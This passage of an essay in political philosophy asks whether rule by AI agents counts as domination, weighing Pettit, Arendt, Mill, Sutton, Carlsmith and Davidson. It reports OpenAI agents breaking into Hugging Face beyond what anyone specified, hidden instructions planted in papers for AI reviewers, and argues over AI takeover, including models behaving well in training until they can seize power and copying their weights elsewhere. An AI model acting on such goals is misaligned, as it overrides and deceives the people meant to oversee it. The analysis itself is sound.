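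Pettit replied to Kolodny in a draft for a seminar on 3 September 2026. He agrees that only natural persons can make someone their inferior, but thinks Kolodny's complaint is too easy to remove. In Ibsen's play *A Doll's House*, Torvald has legal power over his wife, Nora. Pettit argues that, on Kolodny's account, Nora's problem would be solved if Torvald were entirely well disposed to her and perhaps even regretted his power. On the same account, if the executives who controlled a country's AI never used their power and sincerely wished they didn't have it, citizens might have nothing to complain of, even though the executives could change their minds tomorrow.

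Pettit also holds that any agent can dominate people, including a council or a company. So for him, being ruled by a machine differs from being ruled by a person only if the machine is not an agent.

### When the machine makes its own plans

Sparks and Jayaram were confident that machines were not agents. In a footnote, they granted that people could properly blame an advanced AI if it had "something equivalent to a will", but called this scenario remote from their concerns. That was reasonable in 2022, when an automated decision usually meant a score or a rule.

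Pettit's new draft makes the matter easier to judge by defining an agent as a system that can reliably bring about a goal in varying circumstances, guided by its representations of them. He distinguishes agents that make their own plans from agents that follow plans they are given. A local council that tries to reduce dangers to the public has to work out what to do in each new situation. The lifesavers it hires have a ready plan for each of a few emergencies, such as a swimmer with cramp, and only have to recognise which one has occurred.

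Pettit writes about groups of people, but his distinction fits software well. A program that applies a fixed benefit rule is at most like the lifesavers. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face are more like the council, since they pursued a goal for days, taking steps that nobody had specified. It is hard to deny that they were agents by this definition.

Pettit can't easily argue that the machines still had no will because they weren't conscious and didn't care about anything. He thinks that states and companies have wills, and few people believe that a company is conscious over and above its staff. A better reason for doubt is that domination requires more than agency. The agent must be able to interfere in important choices more or less as it pleases, and Pettit adds that it must know it can. A chess program pursues victory in many different positions, but it has no power over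 anyone's life. An AI agent with access to the welfare budget would have such power, and could probably describe it accurately if asked.

The philosopher Seth Lazar is more cautious in *Governing the Algorithmic City* (2024). He thinks that relations between a person and a bot are "thus far" reducible to relations with the people who design, deploy or steer the bot, though generative AI may change this. The reduction works well when those people can predict what the bot will do. It works less well when they learn of its decisions afterwards, as OpenAI did. They are still responsible for deploying it, but it is strange to call a decision they neither made nor expected an exercise of their will.

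AI agents also seem to be bringing back a temptation that automation was supposed to remove, the temptation to please whoever is deciding. In July 2025 the newspaper Nikkei reported that 17 research papers contained hidden instructions to AI reviewers, such as to give only positive reviews. Unlike a speed camera, a language model reads what people write to it, and its answer may depend on how they phrase it. If claimants learned that an AI agent treated humble letters more favorably, they would have good reason to write humbly, and Sparks and Jayaram could no longer say that nobody's fate depends on showing enough deference.

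### Nobody to blame

Sparks and Jayaram also have doubts. They suspect that anyone who imagines being sent to prison by a machine will feel uneasy, even if the sentence is perfectly just, and they try to explain why.

One possible difference between a human judge and a machine is that the human must live under the laws he applies and could be tried under them. But most judges are unlikely ever to be in a defendant's position, so this would count against many human courts too. Another possible difference is that a human judge and a defendant could at least have had each other's lives. Sparks and Jayaram imagine a society that picks rulers for life by lottery when they are young. Everyone there could have been a ruler, but the society would hardly be democratic.

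They prefer a third explanation. When an official judges us, we can blame or resent him in return, and he is likely to feel it. This gives us some influence over him and makes the relationship a little more equal. In a caste system, by contrast, the lower castes aren't supposed to blame the upper ones. People can criticise a machine as they might criticise a bad road, but they can't sensibly resent it. They can blame its designer, but he may be far away and may truthfully say that he couldn't have foreseen the result.

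Sparks and Jayaram aren't sure how much this matters, and note that society isn't a marriage. Their example of a bureaucrat suggests that the complaint can't be about machines alone. A bureaucrat who has to follow strict rules is already rather like a machine, because we can't fairly blame him either.

Hannah Arendt had made a harsher version of this point about human officials. In a bureaucracy, she wrote in The New York Review of Books, "there is nobody left with whom one could argue", and rule by nobody "is not no-rule". In a passage from *On Violence* quoted in The Marginalian's *Hannah Arendt on How Bureaucracy Fuels Violence* (2013), she argued that if tyranny is government that does not have to account for itself, rule by nobody is the worst tyranny, because no one is left who could be asked to answer for what is done.

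Sparks and Jayaram think people become freer when decisions don't express anyone's will, while Arendt warns that this leaves them helpless. Both can be right about different systems. A citizen who can get a bad decision overturned may not much care that nobody in particular made it. If she can't, having no master is no comfort, and it also leaves her with no one to persuade, shame or vote out.

Arendt's definition seems too strong, though. An identifiable dictator who admits to everything and carries on is surely no better than a faceless bureaucracy. Pettit also notes that people can complain to the state about an injustice nobody committed on purpose, because the state can put it right. A government that installs a machine could likewise make a named minister accountable for explaining the machine's decisions and repairing its mistakes, even those he couldn't have foreseen. Citizens could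 then blame him for failing to fix a refusal, even if they might not be able to blame him for the refusal itself.

### A refused claim

Suppose Rosa is claiming unemployment benefit and misses an appointment because she took her son to hospital. By law, the welfare office must refuse anyone who misses an appointment "without good reason". The office could come to refuse her in three ways.

- An official, Martin, decides that Rosa's sister could have taken the boy.
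- A program refuses everyone who doesn't send a medical certificate in their own name within seven days. Rosa's certificate is in her son's name.
- An AI agent questions Rosa, checks the time of the hospital admission, and concludes that she could have telephoned.

The theories differ about who or what she can complain of.

| | Martin | The program | The AI agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparks and Jayaram | He dominates her | It doesn't dominate her, if citizens control the rule | It might, if it has something like a will |
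| Pettit | He dominates her if nobody can check him | The state does, if citizens can't check it | The agent or the state does, if nobody can check them |
| Kolodny | He may be her superior | It can't be her superior | It can't be her superior |
| Müller | He and his managers have power over her | Those who deploy it have power over her | Those who deploy it have power over her |
| Arendt | He can answer for his decision | Perhaps nobody can | It can explain, but perhaps nobody can answer |

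Rosa could plead with Martin, who might relent. She can't plead with the program, but if the office published the rule, she at least knew what it required. The agent is in some ways more like Martin, because it can treat a sick child as a good reason even though no rule mentions children. But that flexibility means she can't be sure beforehand what it will decide. Sparks and Jayaram's case for automation is therefore strongest for the program and weakens as the machine gets better at using judgement.

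An independent tribunal that could quickly overturn the refusal would meet much of Pettit's complaint in all three versions. Rosa would still have whatever complaint she has about ranking below Martin, and she still couldn't resent the program. The tribunal would also need enough judges to keep up with appeals. If the office decides a million claims a year, 5% of claimants appeal and each judge can hear 500 cases a year, it needs 100 judges. If an agent made claims so easy to refuse that appeals tripled, it would need 300. The government might be tempted to automate the tribunal as well, and if it used the same model, Rosa's appeal could fail for the same reason as her claim.

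### What people say they want

People who depend on benefits seem to be warier of AI than everyone else. Mengchen Dong, Jean-François Bonnefon and Iyad Rahwan (2025) asked 3,249 people in the United States and Britain how much accuracy they would give up for faster welfare decisions. The public generally tolerated modest losses, but claimants were consistently less willing to accept AI. Non-claimants also overestimated how willing claimants would be, even when the researchers paid them for accurate guesses. A national majority in favor of automated welfare could therefore consist largely of people who would never have a claim refused.

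The most quoted figures come from IE University in Spain. In 2019 its researchers asked 2,576 people in eight European countries whether they would let an AI make important decisions about running their country, and 25% were at least somewhat in favour. In 2021 they asked 2,769 people in 11 countries about reducing the number of national parliamentarians and giving those seats to an AI with access to citizens' data. Among Europeans, 51% were in favour, rising to 66% in Spain. In China 75% approved, while 60% of Americans were opposed.

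The 2019 and 2021 questions were very different, which may help explain why support in Europe appears to have doubled. Anyone who wants fewer politicians has a reason to say yes to the 2021 question, whatever they think of AI. The countries surveyed also differed, and the British figures suggest no rise. In 2019, 31% of British respondents were in favour. In 2021, 69% were against, so at most 31% can have been in favour. The researchers could have separated the two issues by asking some people only about cutting the number of seats. Without that comparison, we can't tell how much of the support was for AI rather than for having fewer politicians.

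The Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit that surveys people in dozens of countries through its Global Dialogues, reported in 2025 that people tended to trust their AI chatbots more than their elected representatives. But trust in representatives is low in many countries, and trusting a chatbot's advice is different from agreeing to obey it. A user can ignore the advice or ask a different chatbot, and she would lose those freedoms if the chatbot governed her.

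People are less enthusiastic when researchers describe how AI would share power. Christopher Starke and Marco Lünich (2020) asked 572 people to assess European Union decisions made by politicians alone, by AI alone, or by both together. Respondents tended to consider decisions by AI alone illegitimate. They rated the procedures and results of joint decisions about as highly as those of politicians alone, but thought politicians alone gave citizens the most say. This fits Pettit's view reasonably well, since people seem to accept a machine more readily when someone they can vote out works alongside it.

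*Having Your Day in Robot Court* (2022), by Benjamin Chen, Alexander Stremitzer and Kevin Tobia, reports experiments that give some clues about Sparks and Jayaram's unease. Americans considered AI judges less fair than human ones, but the gap narrowed when the AI gave people a hearing and when they could understand its decision. The gap seemed to come mostly from doubts about the AI's accuracy and thoroughness, and less from doubts about whether it understood the people before it. If so, much of the unease might fade as AI judges improved. But the experiments didn't directly test whether people miss having someone to blame.

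Distrust of people can also make AI look better without changing anyone's opinion of machines. In eight experiments with 2,462 people, Mustafa Karataş and Keisha Cutright (2023) found that thinking about God made people more willing to consider recommendations from AI. They attribute this to people feeling small and being reminded that humans make mistakes. The recommendations were about things like food, investments and dental treatment, so the results may not carry over to government, though distrust of politicians could well work similarly. A good test would be to tell half of a survey's respondents that the politicians they distrust would choose the AI, write its instructions and be able to switch it off, and then see how many of them still wanted it to rule.

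## Whether a ruler's origin matters

A machine is only the newest kind of outsider whose rule people might object to. In July 1787 John Jay, later the first chief justice of the United States, suggested to George Washington that only a natural-born citizen should command the American army. The Constitution then reserved the presidency for natural-born citizens, but made an exception for anyone who was already a citizen when the states adopted it. James Wilson, who was born in Scotland and had signed the Declaration of Independence, could therefore have become president. The framers seem to have treated birthplace as evidence of loyalty and ignored it when they had better evidence.

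Other people would mind a foreign president however loyal he was. Similarly, two shoppers might buy only local milk, one because she thinks it is safer and the other because she wants to support her neighbours. A laboratory test showing that foreign milk is just as safe could persuade the first shopper to buy it, but not the second. We can test an objection to a foreign or artificial ruler in the same way, by asking whether it would disappear if we could prove that the outsider would govern just as well as one of us.

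### Government by foreigners

John Stuart Mill's objections to foreign rule are mostly of the first kind. He had spent 35 years working for the East India Company, which governed much of India until 1858. In *Considerations on Representative Government* (1861), he argues that foreigners do not share the feelings of the people they rule, so they can't use their own feelings to judge how their subjects will feel about a law. They have to learn slowly what an ordinary native knows almost by instinct. They depend on local informants without knowing whom to trust, he says, and tend to trust the most servile. Their subjects, meanwhile, struggle to believe that strangers mean them well.

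Mill's example is a popular demand in England that government schools in India teach the Bible to pupils who wanted it. This seemed perfectly fair to the English, but Mill thought Indian parents would never believe that the lessons were voluntary. He pointed out that English Protestants would not send their children to a Catholic seminary that made a similar promise.

The problem was accountability as well as knowledge. Mill wrote that "responsibility to the governed is the greatest of all securities for good government", whereas responsibility to somebody else is as likely to do harm as good. British officials in India answered to the British public, which heard mainly from English settlers and from powerful Indians who had lost their privileges. Mill concluded that Parliament would govern India worse than the Company had. He was defending his former employer, so we should discount this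 conclusion more than his reasons for it.

He also thought foreign despotism was legitimate over peoples he considered "barbarous", as long as it prepared them for something better. The rulers would presumably decide when their subjects were ready, and they would have little reason to hurry.

Mill's two worries apply differently to AI. A system that had learned from everything a people had written might know their customs better than any viceroy did. But if a company trained it to satisfy paying customers, it would still answer to someone other than the people as a whole. The customers would be in the position of the English settlers, and those who merely lived with its decisions would be in that of the Indians.

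### Outsiders who win acceptance

The sociologist Michael Hechter is more optimistic about outsiders. In *Alien Rule*, Hechter (2013) argues that they can become legitimate to the degree that they govern effectively and fairly. Effective rulers provide a growing economy and plenty of public goods that suit the local culture, and fair ones follow proper procedures. In his second chapter, *Alien Rule and Its Discontents*, he counts any case in which members of one cultural group govern another as alien rule, so the book covers company mergers and stepfamilies as well as colonies and military occupations.

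The Republic of Genoa is an encouraging example of rule by an outsider. Its leading clans feuded so badly that in 1194 the city began to hire a foreigner, called a *podestà*, to govern it, usually for a year at a time. He brought his own staff, had to avoid forming local ties, and faced an inquiry into his conduct before he left. His origin counted in his favour because he belonged to none of the clans. People who prefer a machine ruler because it has no friends to reward make much the same argument. But the Genoese chose their *podestà*, paid him and could send him home, so their experience is a poor guide to how people will feel about a foreigner who conquers them.

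Japan's colonies are a harder test of Hechter's theory. Japan ruled Taiwan from 1895 and Korea from 1910, both until 1945, and Koreans resisted more. The theory implies that this difference came from how fairly and effectively Japan governed each colony. But Korea had been a kingdom for centuries, while Taiwan had been a frontier province of an empire whose own rulers were Manchus. Koreans may have resisted more partly because they had lost their own state, which better administration would not have restored.

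Hechter concedes in the book's *Conclusion* that alien rulers often have a lamentable record. Colonial powers mostly wanted markets, labour and raw materials, and occupiers who plan to leave have little reason to invest in good government. His theory explains how outsiders could win acceptance, but it is seriously limited because those who take over someone else's country rarely try to win it.

Acceptance also doesn't show that a ruler has a right to rule. One of Hechter's smaller cases is academic receivership, in which a dean decides that a department can't govern itself and appoints a head from outside. *Academic Receivership as Alien Rule* opens with a saying of the British prime minister Henry Campbell-Bannerman: "Self-government is better than good government." Even if the professors came to like their new head, that wouldn't show that the dean had a right to impose him. Pettit would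 likewise say that a slave's liking for his master doesn't show that the master has a right to rule him.

### Foreignness or exclusion

Recent philosophers of colonialism have tried to explain what is wrong with even a good colonial government. In *What's Wrong with Colonialism* (2013), Lea Ypi argues that colonialism creates a political association that denies some of its members equal and reciprocal terms. A governor who builds hospitals and takes no bribes still denies his subjects such terms if they have no say. Ypi's account doesn't depend on the governor's nationality. A native dictator who shuts everyone else out of government does something similar. The Genoese, or at least their leading clans, had no such complaint about their podestà.

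Mill himself gives a good example in support of this view. He writes that the people of Guernsey and Jersey were closer to France than to England by race, religion and geography, yet nobody had ever heard of disloyalty there. He thought this was because the islanders controlled their own affairs and could become generals, admirals or even prime minister of Britain. In his view, refusing such a post to even one person because of where he came from would insult everyone from the same place.

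In *On the Distinctive Procedural Wrong of Colonialism* (2015), Laura Valentini objects that Ypi's account leaves unclear whether colonialism denies equal terms to individuals or to the group. If the victims are individuals, a conqueror could apparently right the wrong by giving each of them a vote in its own parliament. If the victim is the group, then groups must have moral claims that don't reduce to those of their members, which many liberals deny.

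Algeria is a rough test of whether votes are enough. In 1958 France gave Algeria's Muslims the same vote as its other citizens. In the referendum of July 1962, nearly everyone who voted chose independence. By 1958 France had excluded Muslims for more than a century and was fighting a war against Algerian nationalists, so we can't tell how Muslims would have responded to an equal vote at the beginning. But if a country annexed a peaceful neighbour and immediately gave everyone there the vote, most of us would still think it had wronged them.

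Anna Stilz probably has the best explanation of why. In *Decolonization and Self-Determination* (2015), she argues that people have an interest in being able to see their political institutions as something they have made and maintain together. Annexation takes this away even if the new government counts every vote. On this view, the annexed people lose a shared project without being asked whether they wanted to end it. An immigrant who had joined the project would have as much reason to complain as someone whose family had lived there for centuries.

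So the wrong seems to be exclusion rather than foreignness, provided that exclusion includes having no say in whom to share a government with. People who freely chose a foreigner or a machine to govern them, and could remove that ruler, would have no complaint of this kind. But if a company or a foreign government imposed the machine on them, they would have the same complaint as a colony, even if the machine governed well.

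But equal terms with machines would be hard to define. Mill rejected an imperial parliament with members from Canada, Australia and South Africa because voters so far apart did not debate together or know what one another thought. A parliament shared with AI systems would have a worse problem, because if each system had a vote, whoever owned the most computers could quickly make enough copies to form a majority.

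### Williams's benevolent aliens

The philosopher Bernard Williams thought that our attachment to our own species needed no further justification. *The Human Prejudice*, published in 2006 after his death, answers Peter Singer's charge that favouring humans as such is "speciesism", a prejudice like racism. Williams replies that racists rarely give race alone as a reason. They usually add a false claim, such as that other races are less intelligent. By contrast, people openly give "She is a human being" as a reason for helping someone. They can do so without believing that humans matter more to the universe, because nothing matters to the universe.

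Williams then imagines that benevolent, fair-minded and far-sighted aliens arrive. They know our history well, and conclude that our prejudices are incurable and that this part of the universe will not improve until they remove us. Someone who judged only from an impartial viewpoint might have to agree. Williams thinks the proper response is to ask, "Which side are you on?"

Singer answered that people have asked the same question in racial and religious conflicts, usually to make doubters look like traitors. His reply seems fair, because a white man who refused to defend segregation would also have been letting down "his side".

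The example is also less useful than it looks because the aliens plan to kill people, and people can object to being killed without being prejudiced about who does it. In Astral Codex Ten's *Should The Future Be Human?* (2024), Scott Alexander considers a similar alien fleet and asks whether it was racist of Native Americans not to want English colonists to wipe them out. He thinks the basic rights to life, liberty and property are enough to justify resistance, however advanced the invaders are.

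To find out whether species matters in itself, we should consider a case in which the aliens kill no one. Suppose they want to run one town council, will govern it exactly as well as the present councillors, and will leave if they lose an election. Some residents would surely prefer a human council, and Williams gives them a decent reply to anyone who calls them bigots. But this preference seems too weak to justify much, and it would hardly make a human tyrant better than an alien who obeyed the law.

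### Machines as successors

Some people disagree. The roboticist Hans Moravec described future robots as humanity's offspring in *Mind Children* (1988), and expected them to outgrow us and inherit the world. Richard Sutton, who shared the 2024 Turing Award for his work on reinforcement learning, said in a 2023 talk that people should prepare for succession and not resist it. In a September 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he argued roughly as follows.

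1. No government or organisation speaks for all of humanity, and people do not agree on how to run the world.
2. Researchers will eventually work out how intelligence works.
3. They will not stop at the human level.
4. Over time, the most intelligent beings will gain the most resources and power.
5. Power will therefore inevitably pass to AI or to people whom AI has augmented.

Sutton added that we can choose to see these beings as our offspring and be proud of them, or as strangers and be horrified.

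Others support the view that Musk and Tegmark remember Larry Page holding. Daniel Faggella, who founded an AI research firm, hosted a symposium in San Francisco in June 2025 on how to build a "worthy successor" to humanity. Supporters of effective accelerationism, a movement that wants technology to advance as fast as possible, go further. Alexander quotes from one of their websites, where they profess "no affinity for biological humans or even the human mind structure".

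Sutton's argument shows at most that succession will happen, not that it should, just as a doctor can predict a patient's death without recommending it. The fourth step is also doubtful, since the cleverest people do not generally run countries. Sutton could reply that the gap between people and chimpanzees is a better comparison. If people had no influence over the outcome, it would also be odd to urge them not to resist.

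The comparison with children is more appealing. Most parents hope their children will outlive them and perhaps surpass them, and it would be strange to resent this. But parents don't expect their children to throw them out of the house. They also know from long experience roughly what children are like, and nobody has yet seen how a superintelligence develops.

Alexander takes the view seriously and says when he would accept it. In his optimistic story, AI systems argue about philosophy, make their own art and remember people fondly. In his pessimistic one, a single unconscious machine turns the galaxy into paperclips. He would be more willing to accept successors if they were conscious, were clearly separate individuals, and were curious about more than what helped them reach a goal. He would be most willing if they didn't want to replace us by force. He doesn't expect people to avoid the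 choice by merging with AI. For about ten years after the computer Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov at chess, a grandmaster working with a computer could beat a computer alone, but now the human adds nothing.

None of these conditions is about what the successor is made of, so Alexander uses origin only as evidence of whether they are met. Consciousness matters because without it, nobody would be there to enjoy whatever the machines achieved. It is the hardest condition to check, because machines with no experiences might still write convincingly about being happy.

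### Fear of the unfamiliar

The economist Robin Hanson has argued since 2023 that much of the fear of AI is partiality against minds unlike our own. Our biological descendants will also differ enormously from us, just as we differ from our ancestors, who would find many of our values appalling. We don't think our ancestors had a right to stop us from becoming so different. Hanson therefore asks why we should be so much more alarmed by strange machines than by strange descendants, especially since the machines learn from our own culture.

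This is a good objection to anyone whose only complaint is that the future will be strange, but people fear AI mainly because it might kill or rule those alive now. Children gain power slowly, over decades in which their elders can teach them, argue with them and outvote them, and they usually take over from people who are retiring or dying. A superintelligence might take over within a few years, from people who still wanted to run things. Those people could object just as strongly if the usurpers were human.

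The philosopher Joe Carlsmith has more sympathy with the fear, but worries about what it does to people. Near its start, his essay series *Otherness and Control in the Age of AGI* (2024) discusses Timothy Treadwell, who spent thirteen summers among Alaska's grizzly bears and treated them very gently until one killed him in 2003. Carlsmith admires gentleness towards unfamiliar minds, but wants people to remember that such minds may be dangerous.

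Carlsmith argues that a common reason for fearing AI also applies to people. Those who worry about AI often reason that a mind with slightly wrong values and unlimited power would make the future almost worthless. Other people's values also differ from mine, so by the same reasoning I should dread a future under anyone else's control and try to take control myself. This is Hobbes's anticipation again, with the whole future at stake. Carlsmith would rather rely on the habits that let people with different values live together, such as tolerance, respect for boundaries and sharing power, and would extend some of them to AI.

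One reply to Carlsmith is that people's values differ much less than he suggests. Nearly everyone wants food, friends and healthy children, while an AI might want none of these for anybody. Tolerance also works partly because nobody is strong enough to ignore everyone else, so it may protect AI from us better than it protects us from AI. But Carlsmith's argument does seem to work against a builder who thinks only his own values are safe, because such a builder has no good reason to distrust only machines and not other people.

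### Whether AI would want to rule

How much we should fear an unfamiliar mind depends largely on whether it would want power. Heylighen (2026), in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, thinks AI would not. Animals had to compete for food and mates, so natural selection gave them a drive to take resources and keep rivals away. This drive led to pecking orders in social animals and to wars and coups in people. Developers and customers instead select AI for its usefulness, which Heylighen argues makes it submissive, even sycophantic. On his account, an AI's origin is a reason to trust it more than a human ruler, at least where ambition is concerned.

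The usual reply is that an AI doesn't need an instinct for dominance to seek power. Rendall and colleagues note that more power, more resources and a better chance of survival would help with almost any goal. For example, a man who hates politics might still run for mayor to save a park. Rendall and colleagues also expect states to demand AI that serves their own interests, and they expect states that seek influence to gain ground on those that don't. If a government wants to dominate its neighbours, an AI that is good at dominating them is useful by Heylighen's own standard.

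Heylighen replies that no intelligence could pursue a single goal so ruthlessly. Even a chess game of 60 turns with 30 possible moves at each has about 4 × 10<sup>88</sup> possible sequences, far too many to examine. An AI determined to remove every obstacle to making paperclips would have to consider hurricanes, termites, nesting birds and endless other obstacles. Language models avoid this problem by considering only options that seem plausible in context, and Heylighen thinks human ethics shape which options those are.

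But an AI could ignore some obstacles, such as termites, and still seize power. It also wouldn't need to examine every possible sequence of events, just as Napoleon didn't. Heylighen himself says that people have many competing values and think only about what seems relevant, yet some people become dictators. He also says that the texts models learn from are highly unlikely to contain criminal plans to murder someone or overthrow a government, but *Macbeth* contains a plot to murder a king and take his throne. His argument is good evidence against an AI that craves status as people do, but much weaker evidence against one that takes control because control would help it finish a task.

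### Human and AI takeover compared

In *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover*, Davidson (2025) doubts that we should prefer a human to an AI if one of them is going to seize lasting power over everyone. He works at Forethought and helped write its study of AI-enabled coups, but he calls this argument a rough research note. He observes that today's AI systems are more patient, honest and selfless than most people. Evolution rewarded our ancestors for being selfish when they could get away with it, and ordinary life often rewards us for it too. Developers try to reward AI only for good behaviour, and they can watch it far more closely than anyone can watch a child.

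But average AI systems and average people don't seize power, so we have to compare the ones that would. Suppose we could score the values of people and possible AI systems, where higher is better, and both sets of scores were normally distributed. People's scores have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. AI systems' scores have a mean of 1, because developers try to make them good, and a standard deviation of 3, because we know much less about how they will turn out. If only those scoring below −1 seize power, about 16% of people and 25% of AI systems would do so, with average scores of about −1.5 and −2.8. The AI systems are better on average, but the ones that take over are worse, because their scores spread much further below the cut-off.

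Davidson gives a similar account, then several reasons to doubt it. The table, again using invented numbers, shows how much some of these reasons could matter.

| Assumption | Average human usurper | Average AI usurper |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone below −1 seizes power | −1.5 | −2.8 |
| AI values are less varied (standard deviation 1.5) | −1.5 | −1.7 |
| Only people below −2.5 seize power, but AI systems below −1 still do | −2.8 | −2.8 |
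| Seizing power depends mainly on another trait | −0.5 | −0.1 |

The second row reflects his belief that AI will not care about anything very alien. He thinks the world divides naturally into concepts that people and AI both learn, and that AI's goals will therefore be recognisable and mostly good.

The third row covers the traits a person would need to seize the world. Davidson expects human usurpers to be unusually narcissistic, manipulative or callous. If only the worst 1 in 160 people would seize power, the average human usurper would be as bad as the average AI usurper. He also thinks people are more likely than AI to be sadistic or vengeful. But a dictator who felt completely secure would have less reason to hurt anyone.

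The last row is the most important. Davidson thinks whether someone seizes power depends less on how good his aims are than on whether he respects laws and other people's control. A saint who cared only about results might take over the world to end poverty. In this row, the same shares of people and AI systems seize power as in the first row, but they do so because they lack this respect, which has a correlation of only 0.3 with the rest of their values. An AI takeover would then show that developers had failed to make AI accept human control, but not necessarily that they had failed to make it kind. If the other numbers stay the same, the average AI usurper is better than the average human one whenever the correlation is below about 0.44.

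Davidson leans towards thinking an AI takeover would be less bad, but he sees a large problem with extrapolating from today's friendly chatbots. Future systems may do most of their later training on automated tasks such as programming, where the reward depends on success. They might learn to love solving hard problems and hate running out of time, and then use the future for something no person would value. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face 18 months after he wrote this look more like that kind of failure than cruelty.

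Davidson also posted his note *Human Takeover Might Be Worse than AI Takeover* on the forum LessWrong, where readers objected to his starting point. They argued that a sufficiently capable AI would behave well in training whatever its goals were, because good behaviour would earn it reward and keep it safe until it could take over. Its niceness would therefore be no evidence that its values had a mean of 1 rather than, say, −5. Another reader asked whether anyone had evidence that Claude, Anthropic's model, would stop being nice if it believed it already controlled the world. Researchers could try to deceive a model into believing this, but a more capable model would be more likely to notice the deception.

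A second objection is that AI often learns the wrong goal. One reader mentioned a system that was supposed to identify tumours but learned to identify measuring rulers instead. Researchers worked out what had gone wrong in that case, but a more complex system might have goals that people have no words for.

I find the objection about extinction most persuasive. Nearly everything a human ruler wants, whether love, obedience or terror, requires other people to exist, while an AI might have no use for anyone. In the LessWrong discussion, a defender of Davidson replied that no conqueror has ever been able to do without people. With advanced AI, a Hitler could replace nearly everyone with machines whose company he preferred. That is possible, but if he kept even some people alive, their descendants might one day be free, which extinction would rule out. The chance of that would be smaller than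 under past dictators, because a ruler who controlled advanced AI might find a way not to die. Someone who thinks torture is worse than death could also still prefer an AI ruler to a human one.

*Misalignment or misuse?* (2025) describes a dilemma in which AGI that doesn't share human goals might take over, while AGI that reliably obeys people would give some of them more power than any human can plausibly be trusted with. Alignment work that makes AI more obedient therefore reduces the first danger and increases the second. Rule by AI and rule by a person may also be hard to tell apart, because a human ruler would depend on AI to watch, plan and decide for him, and people would have designed and trained any AI that ruled.

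Some precautions are worth taking whether a human or an AI usurper would be worse. If a company protects its model's weights well, it is harder for thieves to steal an obedient superintelligence and for a disobedient one to copy itself elsewhere. This does not stop the company's own executives from using the model to seize power, because they already have access to it.
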